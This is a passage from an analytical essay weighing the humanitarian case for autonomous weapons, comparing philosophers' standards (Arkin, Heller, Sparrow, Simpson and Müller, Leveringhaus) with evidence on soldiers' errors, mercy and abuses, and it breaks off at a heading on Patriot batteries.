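*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) gives six reasons to expect this. The most persuasive, which Zając and Riesen also give, is that a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who sees a man in a doorway holding something long may die if he waits to find out whether it is a rifle, whereas a robot can wait or move closer.

Robots also feel no fear or anger. They can carry better sensors, including radar that works through walls, and can combine information from many sources faster than people can. They need not share the human habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which may have contributed to the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes they committed, and its presence might make them behave better.

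Arkin supports his low opinion of soldiers with surveys and histories, but he had no comparable record for robots. In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls his laboratory's work "baby-steps" and says the lab had tested a prototype only in simulation. He expects machines to overtake soldiers "not soon and not easily". Even then, he expects this only in narrow situations in wars between states, with soldiers fighting alongside the machines. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards.

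However, if machines do outperform soldiers, Arkin thinks there may be a moral duty to use them. He compares them to precision-guided bombs. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, has said there is a moral imperative to use such bombs in cities, and Arkin finds the two positions hard to reconcile.

A commander will sacrifice a robot only if he can do without it, and a robot that always waits until it is sure of its target will lose fights. Arkin hopes that machines can behave better than soldiers without fighting less effectively, but he describes this as the ideal. An army that had to choose between the two might set the machine to fire sooner, which would reduce the gain for civilians.

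### From equality to perfection

Heller sets a slightly lower bar than Arkin, requiring only that a machine do as well as soldiers in a given situation. He sees no point in fixing a required level of compliance with the law in advance, because all weapons sometimes fail and all soldiers sometimes make mistakes. Critics object that a machine's errors are unpredictable and built into the way it works, but Heller questions why that should matter to the civilians killed. His view would allow an army to replace soldiers with machines that kill just as many civilians, even if its only aim were to save money.

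Sparrow suggests a far higher standard. In *Robots and respect* he imagines someone who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants and defends himself by pointing out that others typically kill three. Nobody would accept this defence, because the two civilians had a right that he could have respected, whatever other soldiers do. Sparrow writes that where innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard is arguably perfection, even though soldiers seldom reach it. An army that deploys a machine it expects to break the rules can defend itself only by comparing death tolls, and many philosophers deny that such comparisons settle what is right in war.

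Perfection here means never breaking the rules. Civilians could still die, because proportionality permits some civilian deaths and a soldier who takes every reasonable care isn't negligent if he mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

A general who sends a thousand soldiers into a town also knows that a few of them will probably break the rules. If such knowledge forbids sending machines, it seems to forbid sending soldiers too, which is a difficulty for Sparrow. Sparrow can answer that each soldier is able to obey, so the general may demand obedience from every one of them. This is a good reason to blame a soldier who disobeys, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the people he kills.

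### The tolerance level

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, agree with Sparrow that benefits to some people don't automatically justify the deaths of others, but they deny that a system must be perfect. They adapt the engineering idea of a tolerance level, by which they mean the degree of reliability a system ought to have. Engineers needn't build a bridge to withstand rain that comes once in 300 years if the money would do more good elsewhere. If such rain destroys the bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

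With some systems, a single failure doesn't show whether the system is good enough. Suppose that the malaria drug mefloquine ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug exceeds that rate, so regulators have to count cases among a large number of patients. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons, too, might permissibly make some mistakes, such as attacking one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. One farmer's death would then not prove that a weapon was unacceptable, but an army couldn't show that the weapon was acceptable without counting such deaths.

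They state the required level in terms of risk. Let r1 be the enemy non-combatants' risk of unjust death from the operations of an all-human force. Let r2 be the same people's risk from the operations of a force that includes the robots. The tolerance level is whichever of these conditions is stricter:

1. r2 is less than r1.
2. r2 is as low as is technologically feasible.

A weapon must meet this standard to be permissible, but meeting it isn't enough. Simpson and Müller leave open, for instance, whether such weapons might make governments too ready to go to war.

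The defence of the standard uses an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 of them will die. One policy halves everybody's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. A second policy leaves only 11, but it raises the risk for a million people to five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives, yet those million people can fairly complain that the government is endangering them to benefit others.

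Simpson and Müller compare robots to a further policy, which removes the risk to half the population and halves it for the rest. The army's own soldiers are like the first group, and the enemy's civilians are like the second. The soldiers benefit more, but the civilians have no reasonable complaint, because they also become safer and no available policy would share the benefit equally.

This reasoning doesn't let an army justify killing more civilians by saving its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller would forbid robots that killed 61 villagers where soldiers would have killed 60, even if the robots saved a hundred of the army's soldiers. The duty to protect soldiers that Strawser argues for could still matter when using robots leaves the villagers no worse off.

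The requirement of feasibility is harder to defend. Suppose a robot kills 40 villagers where soldiers would kill 60, and a better sensor, available next year at great expense, would reduce the figure to 30. A strict reading of the standard might forbid using the present robot, so soldiers would go on killing 60. But Simpson and Müller also describe the requirement as taking reasonable precautions, and they use the example of a bridge to show that cost may limit what is reasonable. On this looser reading, an army could use the robot now but would have to improve it as soon as it reasonably could.

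Leveringhaus is hard to place on this scale. He thinks the gains must make up for the loss of human agency, so a machine that merely equals soldiers fails, but he doesn't ask for perfection. He is also cautious because an armed machine can do far more damage than any single soldier. If a fault made the machine fire at everyone in a market, the deaths might outweigh the lives saved on many careful missions. A low average number of deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety if it comes from too few missions to include a rare disaster.

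### Reliable where, and in whose hands

All these standards except perfection seem to need an error rate for the weapon. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood denies that any weapon has a single rate. Even a rifle has no general jam rate, because it will jam more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a sandstorm can change the rate within an hour. Results also depend on who holds the rifle. A marine in the desert who keeps sand out of it may get better results than a novice in a laboratory.

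Some weapons fail in predictable ways. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest source of radio waves in its path and usually can't tell a military radar from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are present and it destroys the civilian radar, Wood blames the crew for using it in the wrong place. He expects people to remain just as important with autonomous weapons. A robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, and its performance would depend on their skill. So he thinks we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, for a particular task in a particular place.

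Wood is right about this, but testers can deal with the problem of place by reporting many error rates instead of one. The dependence on users is more troublesome. If a well-trained army halves civilian deaths with a weapon, that is poor evidence of what will happen when a militia buys the same model. Although it may be fair to blame a careless crew for the destroyed radar, anyone measuring the humanitarian gain still has to count the people who died there, because predictable misuse is part of a weapon's danger.

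### Can anyone compare a soldier with a machine?

In a reply to Heller (2023), Schwarz and Renic reject a side-by-side comparison of humans and machines as "not productive" because killing has a moral meaning for humans that it cannot have for a machine. They argue that the laws of war were written for people, with human flaws in mind. In their view, Heller lists a soldier's biases as if they were faults in a robot, and so turns war into an engineering problem.

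They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. They apply the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does to Project Maven, an American programme that uses software to propose targets. A person still approves each target, but may approve as many as 80 in an hour. They trace some of Heller's evidence to its sources as well. A figure of 94.78 per cent for the accuracy of object recognition came from the company that made the software, and a figure of nearly 95 per cent for spotting weapons came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

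Even a true accuracy figure of 95 per cent can mislead, because the share of flagged people who are unarmed also depends on how many people in the area are armed. Suppose a detector is right about 95 per cent of armed people and 95 per cent of unarmed people. In a town where 20 of 2,000 people are armed, it will correctly flag 19 of them. But it will also flag 99 of the 1,980 unarmed people, so about five out of six people it flags will be unarmed, and firing at all of them would be a massacre. In a trench system where 1,900 of 2,000 people are armed, the same detector will flag 1,805 armed people and only 5 unarmed ones.

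Heller answers that his critics must say which of two claims they are making. If they refuse to compare soldiers with machines, they would have to reject machines even if these killed fewer civilians, which he finds morally indefensible. If they only predict that machines will do worse than soldiers, they should be ready to change their minds. He also thinks soldiers can obey the laws of war only because the main rules depend on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or a white flag, and machines may be able to recognise these easily. He adds that when a machine's recommendations are accurate, letting a person overrule them may make matters worse.

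Heller's dilemma leaves out people, such as Leveringhaus, who think both results and something else matter. Schwarz and Renic's complaint about imaginary machines, however, is a demand for a better comparison. Heller can accept it without giving up anything important, because he also thinks the comparison should begin with what soldiers and machines can do now.

### Compared with what?

Arkin wants robots to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". But an army without the robot may have choices other than infantry. A drone pilot is in no more danger than a robot and can look through the same sensors, so two of Arkin's six reasons for the robot give little reason to prefer it to a piloted drone. Another of his reasons is that robots could record soldiers' crimes, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do that. The remaining advantages are mainly the machine's speed and its freedom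 from anger and prejudgement.

Sometimes the alternative to an attack by machines is no attack at all. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow discusses the claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. If they did, defenders of autonomous weapons could say that the people put at risk by such weapons would consent to that risk. Sparrow thinks such consent is coerced. The attackers are in effect telling villagers to accept the machines or face the soldiers, and the villagers, who may have done nothing to bring the war about, can't choose to be left alone.

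The same objection applies to Simpson and Müller's starting point. They compare robots to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. But floods are natural, whereas the army creates the danger from its soldiers. It can't take credit for reducing a danger that it had no right to create. If the army has good reason to attack and would otherwise send soldiers, the soldiers' record is a fair baseline. If it would not have attacked because sending soldiers was too dangerous, every civilian the robots kill is an additional death.

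Leveringhaus suspects that precision weapons have already had this effect. Because armies trust them, they use them over crowded cities where they might otherwise have held back or tried non-military means. Each strike may be more accurate than one with an older bomb, but without precision weapons there might have been no strike at all.

Measuring the gain also requires deciding whose lives count. Simpson and Müller's conditions concern the enemy's non-combatants, while Strawser's duty also covers the army's own soldiers. Enemy combatants are the difficult case because the law's rule of proportionality gives their deaths no weight, yet Heller wants to reduce their unnecessary suffering. He remarks that it is always better to disable a combatant than to kill him. If that is true, it is hard to see why the measure should ignore the death of a combatant whom a human soldier would have spared.

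The unit of measurement also matters, because the same weapon can look good or bad depending on the unit. Sparrow's example uses civilian deaths per ten combatants killed. Heller asks how well a weapon performs in a given kind of situation, which suggests a rate per attack. Simpson and Müller's r1 and r2 are the risks people face from all of a force's operations, so they rise if the force attacks more often.

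### Submarines and city streets

Writers who disagree about much else agree that autonomous weapons will do best where there are few civilians. Heller expects machines to match soldiers in the air and at sea long before they do in cities. Simpson and Müller also name space and nearly uninhabited land. Sparrow, who wants the weapons banned for other reasons, accepts that in some of these places they might distinguish lawful targets better than people do. His examples are combat between submarines, combat between aircraft, and attacks on artillery and air defences.

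One reason is that submarines and tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, because they have distinctive shapes and heat or radar signals. The other is that mistakes are less likely to kill civilians where hardly any are present, just as the detector did little harm in the trench. In a city, the weapon would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a fighter from a man who carries a rifle because his community expects it of him. It would also have to notice unarmed people nearby, including children, to judge whether an attack was proportionate. And it would have to distinguish an unconscious soldier, whom nobody may attack, from one lying in ambush.

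Some of these problems remain even at sea. Sparrow points out that a warship holed below the waterline is no longer a threat if its whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, but it may look unchanged on radar. A neutral country's warship may also be passing through. On land, an old tank may be in a playground for children to climb on. Sparrow thinks that confining the weapon to a carefully chosen area would greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the danger to people who must not be attacked.

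Choosing which targets to list as easy takes some care. Simpson and Müller imagined robots guarding the border of eastern Ukraine against Russian tanks and artillery, which are plausibly easy targets. They also imagined robots hunting the pickup trucks on which Islamic State fighters mounted heavy machine guns in Syria. Farmers and builders drive pickups too, so the robots would have to recognise the gun to identify a target.

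A rule that required autonomous weapons to save many lives in every setting would reject the safest ones but could still allow the most dangerous. Submarine crews rarely kill civilians, so even a perfect machine could save hardly any by replacing them. Soldiers in cities kill many civilians, and a good machine could save many of them, but that is also where engineers are least likely to succeed in building one.

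Leveringhaus can avoid this result if "high" means high relative to what is lost. Because a homing torpedo already gives a submarine's crew little chance to show mercy, a small gain might justify replacing the crew with a machine. A machine that replaced an infantryman, who can see his target and decide not to shoot, would have to save many more lives.

### A thousand attacks

A hypothetical campaign shows how much the choice of unit matters. Soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and kill 60 civilians whom they mistake for fighters. Machines carrying out the same attacks would kill 40. The rate would fall from 6 civilians per hundred attacks to 4, and 20 fewer civilians would die.

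Now suppose that the machines are cheap and put no soldiers in danger, so the army attacks twice as often. In 2,000 attacks the machines kill 80 civilians, 20 more than the soldiers would have killed in 1,000, although each attack kills a third fewer on average. The gain disappears once the number of attacks rises by half, because 1,500 attacks at the machines' rate kill 60 people. In general, it disappears when the number of attacks is multiplied by the soldiers' rate divided by the machines' rate. Attacks would have to double to cancel the gain if machines killed half as many civilians per attack, but an increase of about 11 per cent would be enough if they killed a tenth fewer.

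Autonomous weapons may lead to more attacks. Sparrow fears that governments will use force more readily when no pilots die. Leveringhaus expects autonomous weapons to encourage small, secret operations that the public can't scrutinise, though he also warns that nobody can know how many wars there would have been without a given weapon. Schwarz and Renic observe that the designers of targeting systems prize speed and volume.

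But more attacks don't always mean more deaths overall. If soldiers would have needed 2,000 attacks to win the war anyway, they would have killed 120 civilians, and the machines' 80 is an improvement. The additional attacks might also replace shelling that would have killed more people, or end the war sooner. The total has to cover the whole campaign and be compared with what the army would have done without the machines.

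The table applies the four standards to the invented campaign. It counts only civilian deaths and assumes that soldiers would have made 1,000 attacks.

| Standard | Machines make 1,000 attacks and kill 40, not 60 | Machines make 2,000 attacks and kill 80, not 60 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as soldiers in the given situation (Heller) | Met | Met in each attack, though more people die |
| Less risk than from an all-human force, and as little as feasible (Simpson and Müller) | Met if no safer machine is feasible | Not met |
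| Perfection (*Robots and respect*) | Not met | Not met |
| A high gain (Leveringhaus) | Unclear, since he gives no figure | Not met, since there is no gain |

Heller could repair his standard by applying it to campaigns as well as to single situations, which would fit his aim of a war with fewer civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller's reasoning can go wrong for a different reason if someone looks only at total deaths. Suppose the machines let the army move its attacks from the north of a country to the south, where soldiers could never have gone. Deaths fall from 60 to 40, but people in the south, who had been safe, now bear all the danger. They have the same complaint as Lenman's million.

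The result changes again if enemy fighters' deaths count. Suppose that in the original 1,000 attacks the soldiers would have spared 50 lawful targets, all of whom the machines kill. If a fighter's life counts for nothing, the machines are still ahead by 20 civilian lives, but if it counts as much as a civilian's, they are responsible for 90 deaths against the soldiers' 60. The machines and the soldiers come out equal when a fighter's life counts for two-fifths of a civilian's, because the 50 fighters' deaths then offset the 20 civilians saved.

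Anyone who counts the 50 spared men must also count the fighters who die only because cheap machines allow more attacks. An additional 1,000 attacks might easily kill several hundred of these fighters, far more than the number spared.

Some of the spared men will fight on. Say that 20 of the 50 return to their units, that 10 of these die in later battles, and that the 20 kill 15 people in all. The soldiers' mercy then saves 40 men, but 15 other people die. Using soldiers leads to 85 deaths, counting the 60 civilians, the 10 men who died later and the 15 victims. Using machines still leads to 90. If the returning men killed 20 people, the totals would be equal, and if they killed more, using machines would lead to fewer deaths. For someone who gives the fighters' lives no weight, the returning men's victims strengthen the case for machines, which would lead to 40 deaths that count instead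 of 75.

These counts leave out any value that a soldier's freedom to refrain has when he fires anyway. Without an allowance for that value, the comparison depends heavily on how often soldiers show mercy. If the soldiers would have spared 5 men instead of 50, the machines would account for 45 deaths and the soldiers for 60, even if every life counted equally and none of the 5 went on fighting.

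## The record of human fighters

The result of the hypothetical campaign depended on whether soldiers would have spared 50 lawful targets or 5. The best-known statistic on how often real soldiers hold their fire, from the American journalist and army historian S. L. A. Marshall, is probably worthless.

### Marshall's riflemen

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall claimed that in any American infantry unit in combat, no more than a fifth of the men, and generally as few as 15 per cent, ever fired at the enemy. American Heritage describes this "ratio of fire" as the keystone of his reputation. Jordan (2002) notes that Marshall credited one airborne battalion with 30 per cent but thought even elite units fitted the general pattern. Marshall attributed the low rates partly to ordinary men's strong resistance to killing, which most never notice in themselves.

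If that were true, it would matter a great deal to Leveringhaus, because replacing such an army with machines would remove a reluctance to kill that affected most of its riflemen.

Marshall said that he got the figure from group interviews. *S. L. A. Marshall's men against fire* (Chambers, 2003) explains that Marshall gathered enlisted men as soon as possible after an action and asked them open-ended questions about what they had done. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct a battle, because the men can correct one another, but a poor way to count who fired, since a man may not want to admit in front of his squad that he didn't.

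It is also doubtful that Marshall ever counted how many soldiers fired. The papers he left when he died in 1977 contained no statistical analyses and at most a couple of field notebooks. Spiller (1988) reported in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that John Westover, who had assisted Marshall in Europe, couldn't remember him ever asking soldiers whether they had fired. HistoryNet finds the evidence that he made the ratio up convincing.

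Marshall later reported that more than half of front-line soldiers fired in Korea and that close to 100 per cent often did in Vietnam. If his earlier figure for the Second World War is an invention, there is no rise of the kind people sometimes cite as proof that better training overcame a natural reluctance to kill.

Even an honest ratio of fire would not have measured how many soldiers held back out of mercy. Jordan quotes Dwight Eisenhower on the soldier's terror that "to move or show himself may result in instant death", and a man who lies in a ditch for that reason is not showing mercy. Orwell had an enemy in view, could have fired, and decided against it. To count cases like his, someone would have to know what each rifleman who didn't fire could see and why he didn't shoot.

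### The offer at Józefów

A different kind of refusal is better documented. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, send the men of working age to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. Before the policemen began, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, made the unusual offer that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

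About a dozen of the nearly 500 men did so. Others found ways out during the day by asking their sergeants for different duties, hiding, or shooting past their victims. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided the shooting or gave it up. The rest continued until they had killed about 1,500 people.

The case bears on the hope that human troops will refuse immoral orders, rather than on mercy towards lawful targets, because the victims were civilians and killing them was murder. Refusing was fairly safe. The men who stepped out went unpunished, and Browning notes that defence lawyers in the post-war trials never documented a case in which someone suffered severe punishment for declining to kill unarmed civilians. Most of the men shot anyway. Browning attributes much of this to pressure from comrades, since a man who stepped out left the others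 to do his share of the killing.

A defender of autonomous weapons could say that humans were making the decisions all day at Józefów and that this protected almost nobody. A critic could answer that a tenth or a fifth of the men refused, a far larger share than machines would have.

Both are right, but the refusals didn't save the villagers, because other policemen took the refusers' places. A refusal saves someone only when enough people refuse or when nobody else is in a position to kill. The gunner who finds a tank crew asleep may be the only person who ever aims at them, so his refusal would probably save them, at least for that night. Józefów also lends some support to Leveringhaus's other idea, that the ability to refuse has value apart from its results. Most people would say that the dozen men who stepped out did something worthwhile, even though the death toll was the same. It is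 harder to say this of a soldier who declines to shoot an enemy he is entitled to shoot, because he isn't refusing to take part in a crime.

Browning's numbers are estimates. He relied on statements that former members of the battalion gave to West German prosecutors in the 1960s, about twenty years after the killings. The men had an interest in claiming that they had refused, and they may have forgotten or concealed a good deal. A case history this detailed can show the order of events and that refusal was possible, but not how often soldiers in general refuse. A police unit in an occupied country during a genocide is also a poor sample of armies at war.

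### What American troops in Iraq reported

A US Army team surveyed soldiers and marines in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team's task was to assess their mental health and the care they were getting. The military leadership in Iraq also asked for questions about ethics, which no earlier team had included. The sample was 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to the army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). Arkin relies on the results when he argues that soldiers set a low standard for machines to beat.

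The answers about attitudes alarmed many people at the time. The figures below come from the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, the advocacy group Human Rights First, the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and a 2007 Reuters story, *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse*.

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
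|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it will save the life of a comrade | 41% | 44% |
| I would report a member of my unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

About 10 per cent of the troops also reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Among junior male soldiers nine months into their tour, after statistical adjustment, 10.9 per cent reported unnecessarily damaging property and 5.3 per cent reported unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. About a third reported insulting or cursing non-combatants in their presence.

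According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had hostile thoughts had not acted on them. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent. But she had a point about attitudes, since what people say they believe is often a poor guide to what they do. A marine who disagrees that *all* non-combatants deserve respect may be thinking of a man he suspects of hiding bombs.

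The team didn't ask anyone whether he had killed a civilian on purpose, which is the survey's biggest gap for Arkin's purposes. The questions about conduct covered insults, property, blows, and whether the unit modified or ignored its rules of engagement. The team asked about killing only to find out whether troops would report someone else for it. The survey is therefore strong evidence that many soldiers tolerated abuse and some committed it, but it provides no murder rate to compare with a machine's error rate.

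The troops surveyed also do not represent American forces as a whole. Jelinek (2007), in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, reported for the Associated Press that the army had chosen the units with the most exposure to combat. That selection makes the sample more useful for comparison with autonomous weapons, which would presumably replace troops in the same kind of fighting.

Self-reports can understate or overstate misconduct. The questionnaires were anonymous, according to a news story reposted by the blog weiwentg (2007), but soldiers may still hesitate to admit a crime in writing, and a few may boast of things they never did. Some questions also concerned the whole unit, so ten soldiers who report that their unit ignored its rules may all be describing the same incident. The team also had no validated scale for battlefield ethics, and therefore no established norm for judging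 the results.

The survey supports Arkin's view that a machine's lack of anger is an advantage. Harben writes that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to mistreat non-combatants. Soldiers who see more combat also meet more civilians, which might explain part of the difference. But when the army repeated the questions in 2007 and allowed for the time soldiers spent outside their bases, those with signs of mental health problems still reported more abuse.

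Soldiers' conduct can change, however. After the survey, army leaders in Iraq ran training in battlefield ethics and compared the answers of 397 soldiers before it with those of 421 after it. Reports of unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. Some of the improvement may not be real, because soldiers who have just been trained know which answers their officers want. But if even half of it is real, training is a cheaper way to reduce abuses than robots, and the fair comparison for a machine is with soldiers who have had the training.

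### Errors under stress

The soldiers in the invented campaign killed civilians by mistake, not out of cruelty. Heller has collected a large body of research on such mistakes, much of it from shooting ranges and laboratories. He argues against critics who compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly, controls his emotions and hits what he aims at.

Many soldiers shoot inaccurately. In an army study of 2,000 soldiers in simulated combat, a quarter could not hit the 23 of 40 targets required for the lowest qualification. Only 7 per cent hit the 36 required to rate as experts. Police do worse in real gunfights. Between 1998 and 2006, New York officers who came under fire and shot back hit their target 18 per cent of the time. In a crowded street, a shot that misses may hit a bystander. Machines have a clear advantage in accuracy, but an army could get much of it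 by putting a person in charge of a remotely operated gun that aims itself.

Fighters perform worse when they are tired or afraid. One study that Heller cites found that performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory dropped by 25 per cent for each day without sleep. In another, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. High anxiety reduced the accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. When researchers made police officers anxious and asked them to decide whether to shoot, wrong responses nearly doubled, to almost 20 per cent, and some of the suspects the officers shot were surrendering.

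Expectations also change what people think they see. Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face and then, briefly, a man holding either a gun or an ordinary object such as a drill. The cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students hold either a gun or a ball while they judged what other people were holding. Those holding a gun reported seeing a gun more often. The same bias could lead an armed soldier to mistake a farmer's spade for a gun.

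Heller misdescribes one of his main examples when he writes that Joshua Correll and colleagues tested police officers in 2002 and found that they were quicker to decide to shoot Black men. The participants in those experiments were students and other civilians. When Correll tested officers in a study published in 2007, they too were slower to respond correctly when a man did not fit the stereotype. But they made better decisions than civilians and did not require less certainty before shooting a Black man than a white man, apparently because of training or experience.

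This matters because Heller thinks it is almost impossible to train these biases out of soldiers. He has other evidence for this. Experienced naval officers who judged the threat from incoming aircraft in realistic 18-minute scenarios showed the same biases as trainees. A review for the US Army concluded that techniques such as considering the opposite of one's first judgement take time that soldiers in combat may not have. The police result suggests that his claim is too sweeping, since training may correct a quick decision about a gun without improving a slow judgement about an aircraft.

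In an experiment, unlike a survey or a history, researchers can change one thing, such as how tired people are, and see whether mistakes increase. Heller's studies are therefore good evidence that stress causes errors. They don't measure how often soldiers make such errors in war, and some of the effects they report are smaller than they sound. In one study, soldiers were 16 per cent more likely to shoot wrongly after 49 minutes of demanding mental work. If rested soldiers wrongly shot at 5 people in every 100, tired ones would wrongly shoot at about 5.8. Without knowing the rate for rested soldiers, readers can infer little from the percentage about how many people would die.

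No machine took these tests alongside the soldiers, so the soldiers' poor results don't show that a machine would do better. Critics who compare machines with a perfect soldier are still making an unfair comparison. Heller points out that people who supervise autonomous weapons have nearly all the same mental limits as soldiers, which he treats as an argument against relying on supervisors. The officer who decides where to launch the weapon and what it should look for must have these limits too, though he may be better rested.

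### The white Corolla

A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how such a mistake can happen when nobody on the attacking side is under fire. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American intelligence expected another attack and linked it to a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

That morning drone crews began following a white Corolla, which they tracked for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based food charity. He picked up colleagues, visited the charity's office and loaded containers of water into the car. The people watching believed that the office was linked to Islamic State and that the containers held explosives. In the late afternoon Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his family's home. The crew fired a missile and killed ten civilians, seven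 of them children.

Military leaders at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. He also said that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, but that the child would have been easy to miss at the time. Heller, who uses the case to argue against the idea of the ideal soldier, adds that the operators discounted other warnings, such as people moving unexpectedly in the compound.

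The Kabul strike is awkward for both sides. The crew had the power that Leveringhaus values, to call off an attack at the last moment, and they had several hours to use it. But that power protects people only when someone realises there is a reason to use it. The crew believed they had no reason to stop, so it did not save the family.

It is not clear that an autonomous weapon would have done better, because most of the errors came before the final decision. If an officer had told it to find a white Corolla near that office, it might have found the same car and struck it sooner. Software that recognised a child in the courtyard and held fire might have saved the whole family. But an army could install the same software on a piloted drone to alert the crew, who could also have questioned why a suspected bomber was driving home to his children.

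Inquiries like this one can trace an error from step to step, which neither a survey nor an experiment can do. But armies investigate the strikes that draw attention. This strike took place in a capital city full of journalists, and the military might have recorded an identical strike on a remote road as the killing of a bomber. Heller's other cases, the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes destroyed with 290 people on board and the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in 2015, are notorious for similar reasons. Such cases show that bias can have terrible results, but not what share of civilian deaths it causes.

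The reporter Azmat Khan, writing in *The New York Times* in December 2021, analysed the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to the military, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites Khan and her colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites weren't a random sample, so neither figure is a true rate for the whole air war. Still, a gap that wide suggests the military's files are an unreliable baseline for judging a machine.

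Many of the other deaths in those files happened because attackers hit the intended building without knowing that families were inside. A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would not have prevented those deaths unless it could also detect people inside buildings. This limits the humanitarian gain from better target recognition.

### The mercy nobody has counted

These studies give defenders of autonomous weapons a fair amount of evidence of abuse, poor aim and deadly misjudgement by humans. There is much less evidence of mercy. Walzer's cases are anecdotes. None of the philosophers and lawyers who argue about mercy offers a measurement of how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, and there may not be one. Heller is nearly certain that soldiers murder more civilians than their compassion saves, and Zając expects mercy by ordinary soldiers to do more harm than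 good on average, but these are also guesses.

Mercy is easy to overlook and hard to count because it usually leaves nothing to investigate, whereas a wrongful killing leaves a body and sometimes a complaint. A soldier who lets someone go may also keep quiet about it or say that he missed, since his sergeant might think he should have fired, as the one at Anzio did. The army's team in Iraq asked troops about battlefield conduct, including how often they had hit people and broken their property. It could easily have asked how often they had chosen not to fire at someone they were allowed to shoot, but it didn't.

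An army could try to measure how often its fighters spare people they could lawfully kill. It could ask about this in its next anonymous survey, or have reviewers search old drone footage for times when a crew had permission to strike but let the target go without a tactical reason. It could also place harmless but lawful targets, such as sleeping soldiers, in the simulators it already uses to test marksmanship. People may be kinder in a simulator than in a war, so the army would need to check those results against the footage.

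A rough estimate of how often soldiers spare lawful targets might be enough, because an army only needs to know whether the rate is likely to be above or below a threshold. Suppose again that machines would kill 20 fewer civilians than soldiers in 1,000 attacks. If every life counts equally and none of the spared men goes back to fighting, soldiers would have to spare more than 20 lawful targets in those attacks, or one in every 50 attacks, for their mercy to outweigh the machines' accuracy. If an enemy fighter's life counts for half as much as a civilian's, the threshold becomes one in 25.

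Until someone finds the missing number, Leveringhaus can't say that the ability to refrain saves many lives, which weakens his argument if that is why he values it. If he values the ability for its own sake, he doesn't need the number, but he needs some other way to show how much losing the ability matters, and no survey of soldiers can supply that.

The gap doesn't entitle an army to treat the loss of life as zero either. The army has access to drone footage and to troops in the field, and critics of autonomous weapons don't, so if it wants to argue that its soldiers hardly ever spare anyone, only it can check.

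## How autonomous weapons have performed in tests and in war

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons depends on evidence that soldiers make deadly mistakes and that machines make fewer. There is far less evidence for the second claim than the success rates in news reports suggest.

Most of those rates measure how often a weapon hits a chosen object. They do not show whether the object was a lawful target or whether using the weapon reduced civilian harm overall. An anti-tank weapon that hit every vehicle it chose would have a perfect hit rate even if half the vehicles were tractors. If it hit only tanks, it could still kill people in nearby houses or lead an army to attack more often.

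### The Patriot batteries of 2003

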